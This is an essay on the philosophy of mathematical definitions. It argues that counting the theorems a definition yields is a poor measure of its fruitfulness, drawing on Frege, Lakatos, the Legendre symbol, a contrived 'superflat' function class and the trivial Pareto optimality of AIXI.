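One of their examples is Aristotle's work on argument. Debaters in ancient Greece used analogies and examples as well as strict deductions. Aristotle defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which left out the analogies. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises of forms such as "All A are B". Each step made the rules more exact but excluded some arguments that people used.

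Calling this a paradox seems too strong. The zoologists' concept of fish agrees with the everyday one about cod and disagrees about whales, so it can be similar in most cases and informative in the rest. Dutilh Novaes and Reck mention but reject the milder view that the criteria merely trade off against each other.

They also value exactness mainly as a means to fruitfulness. The economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula predicts the later price of a Bordeaux wine from summer temperature, rain at harvest and rainfall the previous winter. It does better than predictions based on the price of the young wine, which depends largely on expert tasters.

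Similarity matters even to someone who only wants theorems. Without it, we could replace "fish" with "prime number" and gain thousands of them.

### True theorems that lead nowhere

Carnap didn't explain how to count theorems. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, points out that any theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them trivial. From a theorem A we can infer "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on. A raw count is therefore infinite for every concept that appears in at least one theorem, so it can't rank these concepts.

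Counting only published theorems avoids this problem, but the count depends on how many people worked on the concept and why. In *Definitions in practice*, Coumans and Consoli (2023) interviewed thirteen research mathematicians and found that social and contingent factors, as well as mathematical ones, help shape definitions. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how large the effect is, but they make it hard to treat a count of published theorems as a purely mathematical fact.

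Some concepts also produce general statements that are true, not quite trivial, and still worthless. Corfield (2005), in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics*, deliberately constructs such a concept. He starts from the fact that 13 and its reversal, 31, are both prime. Reversing the digits of thirteen gives a prime or 1 in every base except 6, where thirteen is written 21 and its reversal, 12, stands for eight. Corfield therefore calls a number "cubeprime" if it is a prime or a perfect cube. Since 1 and 8 are both cubes, this gives the law that the reversal of thirteen is cubeprime in any base.

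The same law holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7. It fails for 11, which is 23 in base 4, because reversing the digits gives 32, which is 14. We can make the law hold for 11 by inventing "cubeprimeproduct", which also allows products of two primes. We could continue indefinitely, adding a concept whenever a law failed.

Corfield contrasts this with another fact about 13, that it equals $2^2 + 3^2$. The primes 5, 17 and 29 are also sums of two squares, but 7, 11, 19 and 23 are not. An odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Explaining this pattern led mathematicians to number systems in which 13 factorises as $(2+3i)(2-3i)$ and so is no longer prime, and from there to algebraic number theory. Both investigations reached a true generalisation from a small fact about 13, but only the second connected that fact to anything else.

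### Definitions that a proof needs

Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic, proposed a different test in 1884. He considered a definition worthless if we could omit it and "leave no link missing in the chain of our proofs".

This seems to count against every definition. Frege himself had written five years earlier that a definition only introduces an abbreviation, and that we can infer nothing from it that we couldn't infer without it. If "prime" is short for "whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself", we can write out the long phrase every time and all the proofs still work.

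Schirn's *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions* argues that Frege changed his mind about what definitions can do. In 1884 he believed that the best definitions make new proofs possible, and that they contain their consequences "as plants are contained in their seeds", not ready-made, as beams are in a house. His example was the definition of a continuous function, which does more than combine existing concepts with "and" or "or". By 1903 he wrote that definitions are useful only for packing a complex content into a short sign.

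Boddy (2021), in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*, finds no conflict, because a definition can both explain a concept that people already have and serve as an abbreviation inside a system of proofs. On her reading, a fruitful definition does both, and it can do so only if the proofs of sentences containing the term use the definition.

Frege, for example, based his definition of number on the idea that two collections have the same number if we can pair off their members, like cups and saucers. To show that the definition captured what we mean by number, he had to derive the familiar laws of arithmetic from it. The definition "a number is a multitude of units" would fail his test if a textbook opened with it and never used it again. Boddy notes in *Frege's unification* that in 1914 he compared such unused definitions to stucco ornaments on a building. This supports her view that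 he kept the requirement, although he no longer used the word "fruitful" for it.

Frege's test depends on whether the proofs of the laws we already accept need the definition, not on how many extra theorems it yields. "Cubeprime" passes half the test, since the proof of Corfield's law has to use its definition, but it doesn't explain a concept that anyone already had.

Lakatos was also interested in what proofs need, but he thought that they should be allowed to change the definition. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

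$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4.

One response is to say that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It removes one counterexample but gives us no reason to think that the remaining solids obey the formula. He preferred to look at the proof, in which we remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because its inner surface is a separate closed box. Restricting the theorem to polyhedra whose surface we can stretch flat in this way excludes the hollow cube for a reason that comes from the proof. Lakatos called the result a *proof-generated* concept.

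A definition can fit a theorem too closely. If we defined a polyhedron as any solid for which $V - E + F = 2$, Euler's formula would be true of every polyhedron by definition, and we would learn nothing from it. The stretching condition is better because we can check it without counting corners, edges and faces, so we learn something new from the formula.

Werndl (2009) argues in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* that being needed to prove a conjecture is a good reason for a definition only if the conjecture is worth proving. To test how common such "proof-generated" definitions are, Werndl studied how mathematicians justified the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and found that only one was proof-generated.

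Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures the most information that a system can produce per step on average. It is 1 bit for repeated tosses of a fair coin and about 2.58 bits for throws of a fair die. Mathematicians suspected that two systems could be different even when the standard method of comparing their spectra could not distinguish them. That method cannot distinguish the coin from the die. Equivalent systems must have the same entropy, so the difference in entropy proves that these two are not equivalent.

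Werndl adds three other ways to justify a definition:

- It can capture an informal idea that helps us describe the natural world. Entropy also qualifies here, because it makes the idea of a system producing information precise.
- It can be equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that we already value. The radius of convergence of a power series tells us how far from the centre the series still has a finite sum. An equivalent definition gives a formula for it in terms of the coefficients. For $1 + 2x + 4x^2 + 8x^3 + \dots$, the formula gives 1/2.
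- It can remove a redundant requirement from an accepted definition. Measure theory uses collections of sets that are closed under complements, countable unions and countable intersections. The last requirement follows from the other two, so many textbooks drop it.

Her study covers one field, and she extends its conclusions to most of mathematics from her general knowledge. But a single field is enough to refute the claim that good modern definitions always come from proofs. Her discussion of entropy also bears directly on counting. She regards entropy's neat connections to other notions of randomness as a good feature but not a sufficient justification. If there were no other reason to study entropy, we would still have to ask why it was worth considering.

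### Significant consequences and the Legendre symbol

Spivak's remark about Stokes' theorem was that, like many fully evolved major theorems, it is trivial because its terms "have been properly defined" and yet has significant consequences. In modern notation the theorem reads

$$\int_M d\omega = \int_{\partial M} \omega,$$

which means that adding up the change in a quantity throughout a region gives the same result as adding up the quantity along the boundary. The simplest case is familiar from driving: adding up a car's velocity over a journey gives the difference between its final and initial positions.

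Because the consequences must be significant, a definition isn't fruitful merely because it makes theorems easy to prove. Our rigged definition of a polyhedron, for example, makes a famous theorem trivial, but nothing of interest follows from it. Tappenden therefore asks what makes a consequence significant. He suggests that one mark of significance is helping to answer a "why?" question that mathematicians care about. He doesn't think this is the only mark, but he uses it because philosophers understand explanation better than the alternatives.

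His main example is the Legendre symbol, a piece of notation from number theory. Call a number a square modulo 7 if it leaves the same remainder on division by 7 as some perfect square does. The squares 1, 4 and 9 leave remainders 1, 4 and 2, and no other nonzero remainders occur, so 3 is not a square modulo 7. For a prime $p$ other than 2, the Legendre symbol is

$$\left(\frac{n}{p}\right) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ does not divide } n \text{ and } n \text{ is a square modulo } p,\\ -1 & \text{if } n \text{ is not a square modulo } p,\\ 0 & \text{if } p \text{ divides } n. \end{cases}$$

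Mathematicians use it to state the law of quadratic reciprocity. For two different odd primes $p$ and $q$, the law relates the question whether $p$ is a square modulo $q$ to the question whether $q$ is a square modulo $p$. The two questions have the same answer unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case the answers are opposite. With the Legendre symbol, the whole law fits on one line:

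$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) = (-1)^{\frac{(p-1)(q-1)}{4}}$$

| Primes | Is the first a square modulo the second? | Is the second a square modulo the first? | Product of the symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 and 7 | No | No | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | No | Yes | −1 |

The law's uniformity can at first seem like a trick, because the definition of the symbol hides the separate cases. We could also "unify" the theories of milkshakes and of the planet Saturn by inventing a word for anything that is either. In 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to reduce the eight cases in one of Carl Friedrich Gauss's proofs to two. That is convenient, but a sceptic could say it shows only that people dislike long proofs.

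Tappenden's answer is that mathematicians can investigate whether the symbol is artificial. One early sign that it isn't is that it respects multiplication:

$$\left(\frac{mn}{p}\right) = \left(\frac{m}{p}\right)\left(\frac{n}{p}\right)$$

For example, neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, so each has symbol −1. Their product, 15, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7 and is therefore a square modulo 7, so its symbol is $1 = (-1)(-1)$. A definition that listed arbitrary cases would be unlikely to preserve products in this way.

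Stronger evidence came from the later search for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, and for a reason why two primes should be related at all. In 1900, David Hilbert made finding the most general law one of his famous problems. In 1927, Emil Artin proved a law that covers quadratic reciprocity, cubic reciprocity and much else. It uses a function called the Artin symbol, which reduces to the Legendre symbol in the quadratic case. Artin's function was part of an explanation of the law, so the three cases in the older definition now have a common source.

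Being a special case of something more general doesn't by itself make a concept fruitful. As Tappenden notes, we can generalise any function, and most of the generalisations are uninteresting. The Legendre symbol proved fruitful because its generalisation explained facts that had puzzled mathematicians for over a century. Nobody could have predicted this from the form of the symbol's definition, which looks as disjointed as that of "cubeprime".

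A second example, the definition of a prime, shows even more clearly why counting theorems isn't enough. Schools define a prime as a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Algebraic number theory defines it as a number that, whenever it divides a product, divides at least one of the factors. Both definitions pick out the same primes among the whole numbers above 1, so the same theorems about those primes are true under both.

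They come apart in larger number systems. If we add $\sqrt{-5}$ to the whole numbers, then

$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}).$$

The number 2 still has no proper factors, but it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor, so it is prime only in the school sense. Number theorists adopted the second definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it. Counting theorems about the ordinary primes could not have favoured it, because both definitions pick out the same ordinary primes.

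### Questions and goals

Significance depends partly on what we want to know. Coumans and Consoli cite Audrey Yap's comparison of the Legendre symbol with the modulus relation, which says that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. Yap found the Legendre symbol highly fruitful for proving reciprocity but thought that the modulus relation applies more generally, so it is hard to say which is more fruitful without naming a purpose.

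Philip Kitcher builds this into his account. He objects that Carnap's standard doesn't suit biology, the earth sciences or the human sciences, where few important results are universal laws. For Kitcher, a scientific concept is fruitful if it helps to answer significant questions, whether these matter for practical reasons or out of curiosity. For the concept of a gene, he lists four:

- Can we reduce genetics to physics and chemistry?
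- Can we speak of a "gene for" some trait without implying that genes alone determine it?
- How can we find the genes in a fully sequenced genome?
- How can we compare the complexity of different genomes?

A definition of "gene" that helped with the third question would be valuable even if nobody ever used it to state a law.

Mark Pinder replaces questions with goals, partly because some aims are awkward to phrase as questions. On his account, a new concept is fruitful to the extent that adopting it would advance, through the ordinary course of inquiry, the theoretical goals of the person or institution replacing the old concept.

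His example is the definition of a planet. Until this century, astronomers had nine standard examples and no agreed definition. Then they discovered Eris, a distant body similar to Pluto, and were unsure whether it was a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered two definitions. The first required a planet to orbit the sun and be large enough for its own gravity to make it round. This would have included both Pluto and Eris. The second also required a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which excludes them.

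According to Pinder, the union's own statements show that it wanted clear names and a classification that reflected current knowledge. Both definitions met the first goal about equally well. For the second, he relies on the astronomer Steven Soter, who divided each body's mass by the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The result is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets, 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. The gap reflects how the solar system formed, since a planet is a body that swept up or scattered nearly everything around it. The definition the union chose was therefore more fruitful by the union's goals.

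The phrase "through the ordinary course of inquiry" excludes lucky accidents. Suppose a muddled definition of a planet annoyed an astronomer so much that she reexamined the problem and made a discovery. The definition would have caused progress, but Pinder wouldn't call it fruitful.

One worry is that people could choose goals to suit their concepts. Pinder replies that a goal counts as theoretical in science only if reaching it would improve a theory in some recognised respect, such as scope, coherence or fit with the evidence. He also allows that we can criticise a goal on other grounds. This excludes the worst cases, but people with different goals can still reach different verdicts on the same concept. Pinder also accepts that comparing amounts of progress takes judgement.

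### Counting theorems or weighing them

| Account | What we would check | Role of the number of theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Carnap | How many general statements the concept helps us to formulate | It is the measure for logical concepts |
| Frege, as Boddy reads him | Whether the proofs of the expected laws use the definition | None beyond those laws |
| Lakatos | Whether the proof of a valuable conjecture needs it | One theorem can be enough |
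| Werndl | Whether there is a good reason for it, of which proof-generation is one kind | Not a sufficient reason |
| Tappenden | What its consequences explain | Theorems count according to their significance |
| Kitcher | Which significant questions it helps to answer | Only theorems that help with an answer count |
| Pinder | How far it advances the relevant goals | Depends on the goals |

Carnap's account is a special case of Pinder's. If the goal is to formulate as many general statements as possible, the number of statements measures progress toward it. Anyone who judges fruitfulness by that number therefore has to explain why formulating many general statements should be the goal.

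It is hard to measure a definition's fruitfulness in mathematics by counting theorems, because a good definition can reduce their number. The fundamental theorem of calculus, Green's theorem and the divergence theorem used to be separate results, but the definitions behind the modern form of Stokes' theorem make them special cases of it. Similarly, quadratic reciprocity stated without the Legendre symbol needs several clauses, each of which could be published as a separate theorem.

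Weighing theorems avoids this mistake, but it can take a long time. Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced his symbol in 1798, and Artin proved his law 129 years later. Frege's and Lakatos's tests are quicker, since we can check whether a proof uses a definition as soon as the proof is written, but we still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

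## Does the AIXI case discredit counting theorems?

The AIXI case seems to supply an easy argument against judging a definition by the number of theorems it yields:

1. AIXI's optimality notions yielded many theorems.
2. Those notions turned out to be degenerate.
3. A good measure of a definition's quality would not give degenerate definitions a high score.
4. So the number of theorems is not a good measure of a definition's quality.

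The conclusion is probably right, but AIXI is weaker evidence for it than the argument implies. A clearer example comes from calculus, where a definition can look reasonable, yield many theorems, and still be worthless.

### Theorems about superflat functions

Let $f$ be a function from real numbers to real numbers, and call it "superflat" if there is a constant $C$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

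$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^2 .$$

If two inputs are 0.01 apart, for example, the outputs differ by at most $C/10{,}000$. We can prove quite a lot about these functions:

- The sum of two superflat functions with constants $C$ and $D$ is superflat with constant $C + D$.
- If $f$ is superflat, so is $\sin f$, because the sine of a number never changes by more than the number does.
- If a sequence of superflat functions shares the constant $C$ and converges at every point, the limit is superflat with the same constant.
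- The average of $f$ between 0 and 1 differs from the average of its values at 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 by at most $C/10{,}000$, because every point lies within 0.01 of the next value on the list.
- The slope between $x$ and $x+h$ is at most $C|h|$, so the derivative of $f$ is zero everywhere.

The last result gives the game away, because a function on the whole real line with zero derivative everywhere is constant. We can also show this directly by going from $x$ to $y$ in $n$ equal steps. Each step changes $f$ by at most $C(|x-y|/n)^2$, so

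$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le n \cdot C\left(\frac{|x-y|}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{C\,|x-y|^2}{n}.$$

With $C = 1$ and two points one unit apart, the difference is at most 0.1 with ten steps and at most a millionth with a million steps. We can take as many steps as we like, so the difference is zero.

All the theorems on the list are still true, but they apply only to constant functions. The one about averages is less practical than it looks, because any single value of $f$ already equals its average. The definition does separate constant functions from all others, but it is equivalent to "constant", a term we already had.

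This mistake is easy to make because similar definitions are useful. An exponent of 1 instead of 2 gives the Lipschitz condition, which mathematicians use all the time. The proofs about sums, sines and limits work for any positive exponent, so someone who proved them in general wouldn't notice anything odd about an exponent of 2.

Whether a function is superflat also depends on the domain. On the whole numbers, $f(n) = n$ is superflat with $C = 1$, because two different whole numbers are always at least 1 apart, while $f(n) = n^3$ is not superflat. Pareto optimality similarly depends on the class of environments. Hutter proved his theorem for every class, and the same proof applies even when the class is so rich that Pareto optimality excludes no policy.

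### How much rests on Pareto optimality?

Together, AIXI's optimality notions yielded many theorems, but Pareto optimality yielded very few. Hutter's 2002 paper contains eight numbered theorems. Two are about the linearity of value, two about Pareto optimality, one about balanced Pareto optimality and three about self-optimizing policies. If we deleted the definition of Pareto optimality and its two theorems, the other six proofs would still work. Most of those proofs depend on linearity, which is not a notion of optimality.

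Leike's chapter on optimality has two theorems about Pareto optimality, one showing that AIXI is Pareto optimal and the other that every policy is. It also has at least seven theorems about asymptotic optimality, which does distinguish between policies. Counting theorems would therefore rank these two notions correctly. Universal intelligence is a better example for critics of counting because there are many results about it, although a good share of them show how much it depends on the prior.

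Pareto optimality appears only in the conclusions of these theorems, while asymptotic optimality also appears among the assumptions, and this difference is more telling than the number of theorems about each. Leike's regret theorem, for instance, assumes a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean and derives a bound on the reward it loses.

The gap that defines asymptotic optimality is also useful in calculations. Kim and Lee bound it using the amounts an agent could gain by changing a single action and otherwise keeping its policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if no such change can gain more than 0.01 after any later history, the gap is at most $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$. Pareto optimality supports no such calculation in AIXI's class, because every policy is Pareto optimal there.

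### Which definition is at fault?

Hutter presented Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition, so the triviality theorem doesn't contradict him. A condition that every policy meets is still necessary, but it doesn't set AIXI apart, so later summaries are wrong to list it as one of AIXI's achievements.

The premise that AIXI's optimality notions are degenerate is also too sweeping. No policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's class of environments, but self-optimization is informative for ergodic Markov decision processes. Balanced Pareto optimality is degenerate only if nothing outside the definition determines the prior, and asymptotic optimality isn't degenerate, at least with geometric discounting.

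We also have to judge AIXI's definition separately from the definitions of its optimality. Every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, but AIXI still has the highest value in its mixture. The results about AIXI's learning and computability don't depend on Pareto optimality, so we can't count them as theorems that Pareto optimality yielded.

The dogmatic prior is more damaging to AIXI itself, because it changes what AIXI does. But it shows that AIXI's definition is incomplete without a prior, which would be a fault even if Pareto optimality were a demanding standard.

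### What a single failure can show

Superflat functions are a counterexample to the claim that a definition's quality is just the number of theorems it yields, so we don't need AIXI to refute it. Carnap came close to this claim in his account of the fruitfulness of logical concepts, but he treated fruitfulness as one of four virtues.

A more modest view is that the number of theorems is evidence of a definition's quality. One failure does little to weaken this view. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of definitions with many theorems are good, compared with 10% of those with few. Counting theorems would then be quite informative, even though 40% of the definitions with many theorems would be bad.

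The alternative hypothesis is that counting is useless and only 10% of definitions are good, however many theorems they yield. A randomly chosen definition with many theorems is bad with probability 0.9 under this hypothesis and 0.4 under the previous one. If we start with even odds and one such definition turns out to be bad, the probability that counting is useless rises from 50% to about 69%.

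The AIXI case gives critics of counting theorems little support. It was chosen because some of AIXI's optimality notions failed, so it is almost no evidence of how often such failures happen. Estimating the rate would require a sample of definitions from old journals, a count of the theorems about each, and judges who decide which definitions failed without knowing the counts.

AIXI does show, though, that the problem isn't confined to artificial examples like the calculus one. A student who looks for a nonconstant superflat function soon finds that none exist, but Pareto optimality remained among AIXI's results for thirteen years, in the work of people who knew the subject very well.

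Counting theorems can also underrate good mathematics. Tappenden cites a list of 221 proofs of quadratic reciprocity that use significantly different techniques, but they count as only one theorem. Gauss, who found eight proofs himself, thought that finding new proofs of known truths was often "at least as important as the discovery itself".

### Do the negative results count in the definitions' favour?

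"Every policy is Pareto optimal" is itself a theorem about Pareto optimality, so a defender of counting theorems could count it in the definition's favor. This is a serious point. Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be "universally optimal" was too vague to prove or refute. Leike could challenge it only because the literature contained exact candidate definitions, which he could examine one at a time.

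Lakatos would probably have counted some of this work as progress. He wanted mathematicians to respond to a counterexample by finding the condition that the proof needs and adding it to the theorem. Leike did this for regret. Heaven-and-hell environments show that sublinear regret is impossible in general, so he added the condition that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

The condition isn't empty. If the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, it holds in every finite-state environment where the agent can always travel between the states that matter in the long run. Leike also explains how the theorem can fail if we drop its conditions on the discount weights:

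- If some steps have zero weight, the agent may throw away reward at those steps.
- If the weights swing between high and low values, the agent may take its losses whenever the weight is low.
- If the number of future steps that matter grows in proportion to time, the agent may spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

Pareto optimality was not revived in this way. The proof that it is trivial identifies the buddy environments as the cause, but removing them would leave a class less general than the one AIXI was designed for. Calling the reference machines behind the bad priors unnatural only because they cause trouble would be what Lakatos called monster-barring.

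Pinder's account of fruitfulness excludes progress that a definition causes by accident. This doesn't exclude the triviality theorem, because its proof uses the definition throughout, and working out what follows from a definition is an ordinary part of mathematics. But we learn mostly about the definition from the theorem, and very little about which agents are good.

Pareto optimality also didn't contribute to the development of agents that explore more than AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter's exploring agent and BayesExp both came before the triviality theorem, and the later proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal doesn't use Pareto optimality. If the goal was to find a standard that separates good agents from bad ones, ruling out Pareto optimality was a small step towards it.

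If we gave a definition full credit for theorems that show it is useless, the definition of superflat functions would also count as fruitful, since the proof that they are constant is short and rather elegant. It seems better to credit such definitions for being exact, which Carnap listed as a virtue separate from fruitfulness.

### Five tests that work better than counting

A good way to check whether anything fails the definition is to take the worst candidate one can think of and try to prove that it fails. In AIXI's class, an obvious choice is the agent that repeats one action forever. No policy dominates it, because some environment in the class rewards repeating that action.

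**Does anything meet it?** Examples that are too simple to need the definition shouldn't count. Superflat functions fail this test because only constants qualify.

**Does the verdict survive a change of arbitrary parameters?** For AIXI, the parameter to vary is the prior, or the reference machine behind it.

Universal intelligence is not an independent standard for judging AIXI, since Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's optimality guarantee serves as the basis for the score. A measure derived from the agent it ranks highest may still be right, but it needs a separate argument.

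Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal uses nothing specific to AIXI, because it works for any Bayesian agent with positive weights. General theorems can be very valuable, but they give no reason to prefer one of the objects they cover to another.

The table applies the tests to the optimality notions for AIXI's class of environments, with geometric discounting. Each notion must hold for a single policy in every environment in the class. The last column is about the proof that some agent meets the notion.

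| Notion | What fails it? | What meets it? | Same verdict under every prior? | Independent of AIXI? | Does the proof use anything specific to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal reward at every step | Every policy | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No agent meets it |
| Optimal policy in the true environment | Every policy | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No agent meets it |
| Pareto optimality | Nothing | Every policy | Yes | Yes | No |
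| Balanced Pareto optimality, or maximal universal intelligence | Many policies | AIXI | No | No | Only AIXI's definition |
| Bayes optimality under a given prior | Many policies | AIXI | No | No | Only AIXI's definition |
| Probably approximately correct | Every policy | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No agent meets it |
| Self-optimizing | Every policy | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No agent meets it |
| Asymptotic optimality | AIXI, among others | Inq | Yes | Yes | Yes, Inq's way of exploring |
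| Sublinear regret | Every policy | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No agent meets it |

The row for "probably approximately correct" needs an argument, because Leike says only that concrete results of this kind are likely impossible. Suppose a policy has to come within 0.1 of the best value after 1,000 steps, with 95% probability, in every environment. Take two environments that give no reward until step 2,000 and then offer a choice between two doors. In one, the left door leads to heaven and the right door to hell. In the other, the doors are swapped.

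The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it goes left with probability $p$ when it reaches the doors, its value is $1-p$ below the best in one environment and $p$ below the best in the other, so at least one of these gaps is 0.5 or more. Even if $p$ depends on the agent's earlier coin tosses, the agent falls at least 0.5 short with probability at least 0.5 in one of the two environments. We can place the doors after any deadline, so no policy meets the standard.

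Bayes optimality depends on the prior. Requiring only that a policy be optimal under *some* prior removes this dependence, but with a finite lifetime the revised definition excludes nothing, because every policy is optimal under the indifference prior. Fixing one fault can easily introduce another, so it is worth repeating all the tests after every change.

Only asymptotic optimality passes all five tests, and it is still a questionable goal because it can require an agent to take reckless risks. We can use the tests to find definitions that fail to distinguish between agents, but to tell whether a definition favours the wrong agents, we have to consider what we wanted the definition for.

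### Why did a half-page proof take thirteen years?

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is. Difficulty can't explain the delay, since the later proof takes about half a page and needs little more than the heaven and hell environments, which Hutter was already using as an example in 2003. He had also remarked, in his work on prediction, that every algorithm for search and optimisation is Pareto optimal.

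Leike and Hutter don't say why it took so long, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely one seems to be that Pareto optimality appeared only in conclusions and nobody needed it for anything else. If a later proof had relied on it to rule out some foolish policy, the proof would have failed and its author would have found out why.

The generality of the original theorem probably helped to hide the problem, which appears only when the definition is combined with AIXI's own class. The theorem gave no reason to examine that class in particular. People naturally asked whether AIXI met the standard, and once they knew it did, they had little incentive to ask what else met it, especially since Hutter had already moved on to stronger notions.

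Few people work on AIXI, so few were likely to check its theorems. Like the Pareto optimality result, the theorem on self-optimizing policies went unexamined for years. Leike describes it as "a source of great confusion" because the version in Hutter's 2005 book isn't explicit about which policy produces the histories. Both theorems are correct, and checking their proofs for errors wouldn't have shown whether we can learn anything about AIXI from them.

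### Counting when theorems are cheap

When a theorem takes a skilled person months to prove, a large number of theorems about a definition is at least evidence that many people thought it worth studying. It is much weaker evidence now that AI systems can solve major open problems quickly. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a statement by 25 Fields medallists, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warns that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could harm the growth of new ideas. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, though the field's economic incentives treated it as the product long before anyone trained a model. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026),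 M. Levent Doğan agrees that the number of proved statements is a poor standard, but points out that universities and journals have themselves long rewarded output. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies there that the medallists' objections "will not age well", partly because mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. This is a fair point about using theorems, but it doesn't help us judge definitions. A machine could quickly prove a thousand correct theorems about superflat functions, even though the only such functions are constants. It could also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class, which would be a correct theorem about a definition that doesn't distinguish one policy from another.
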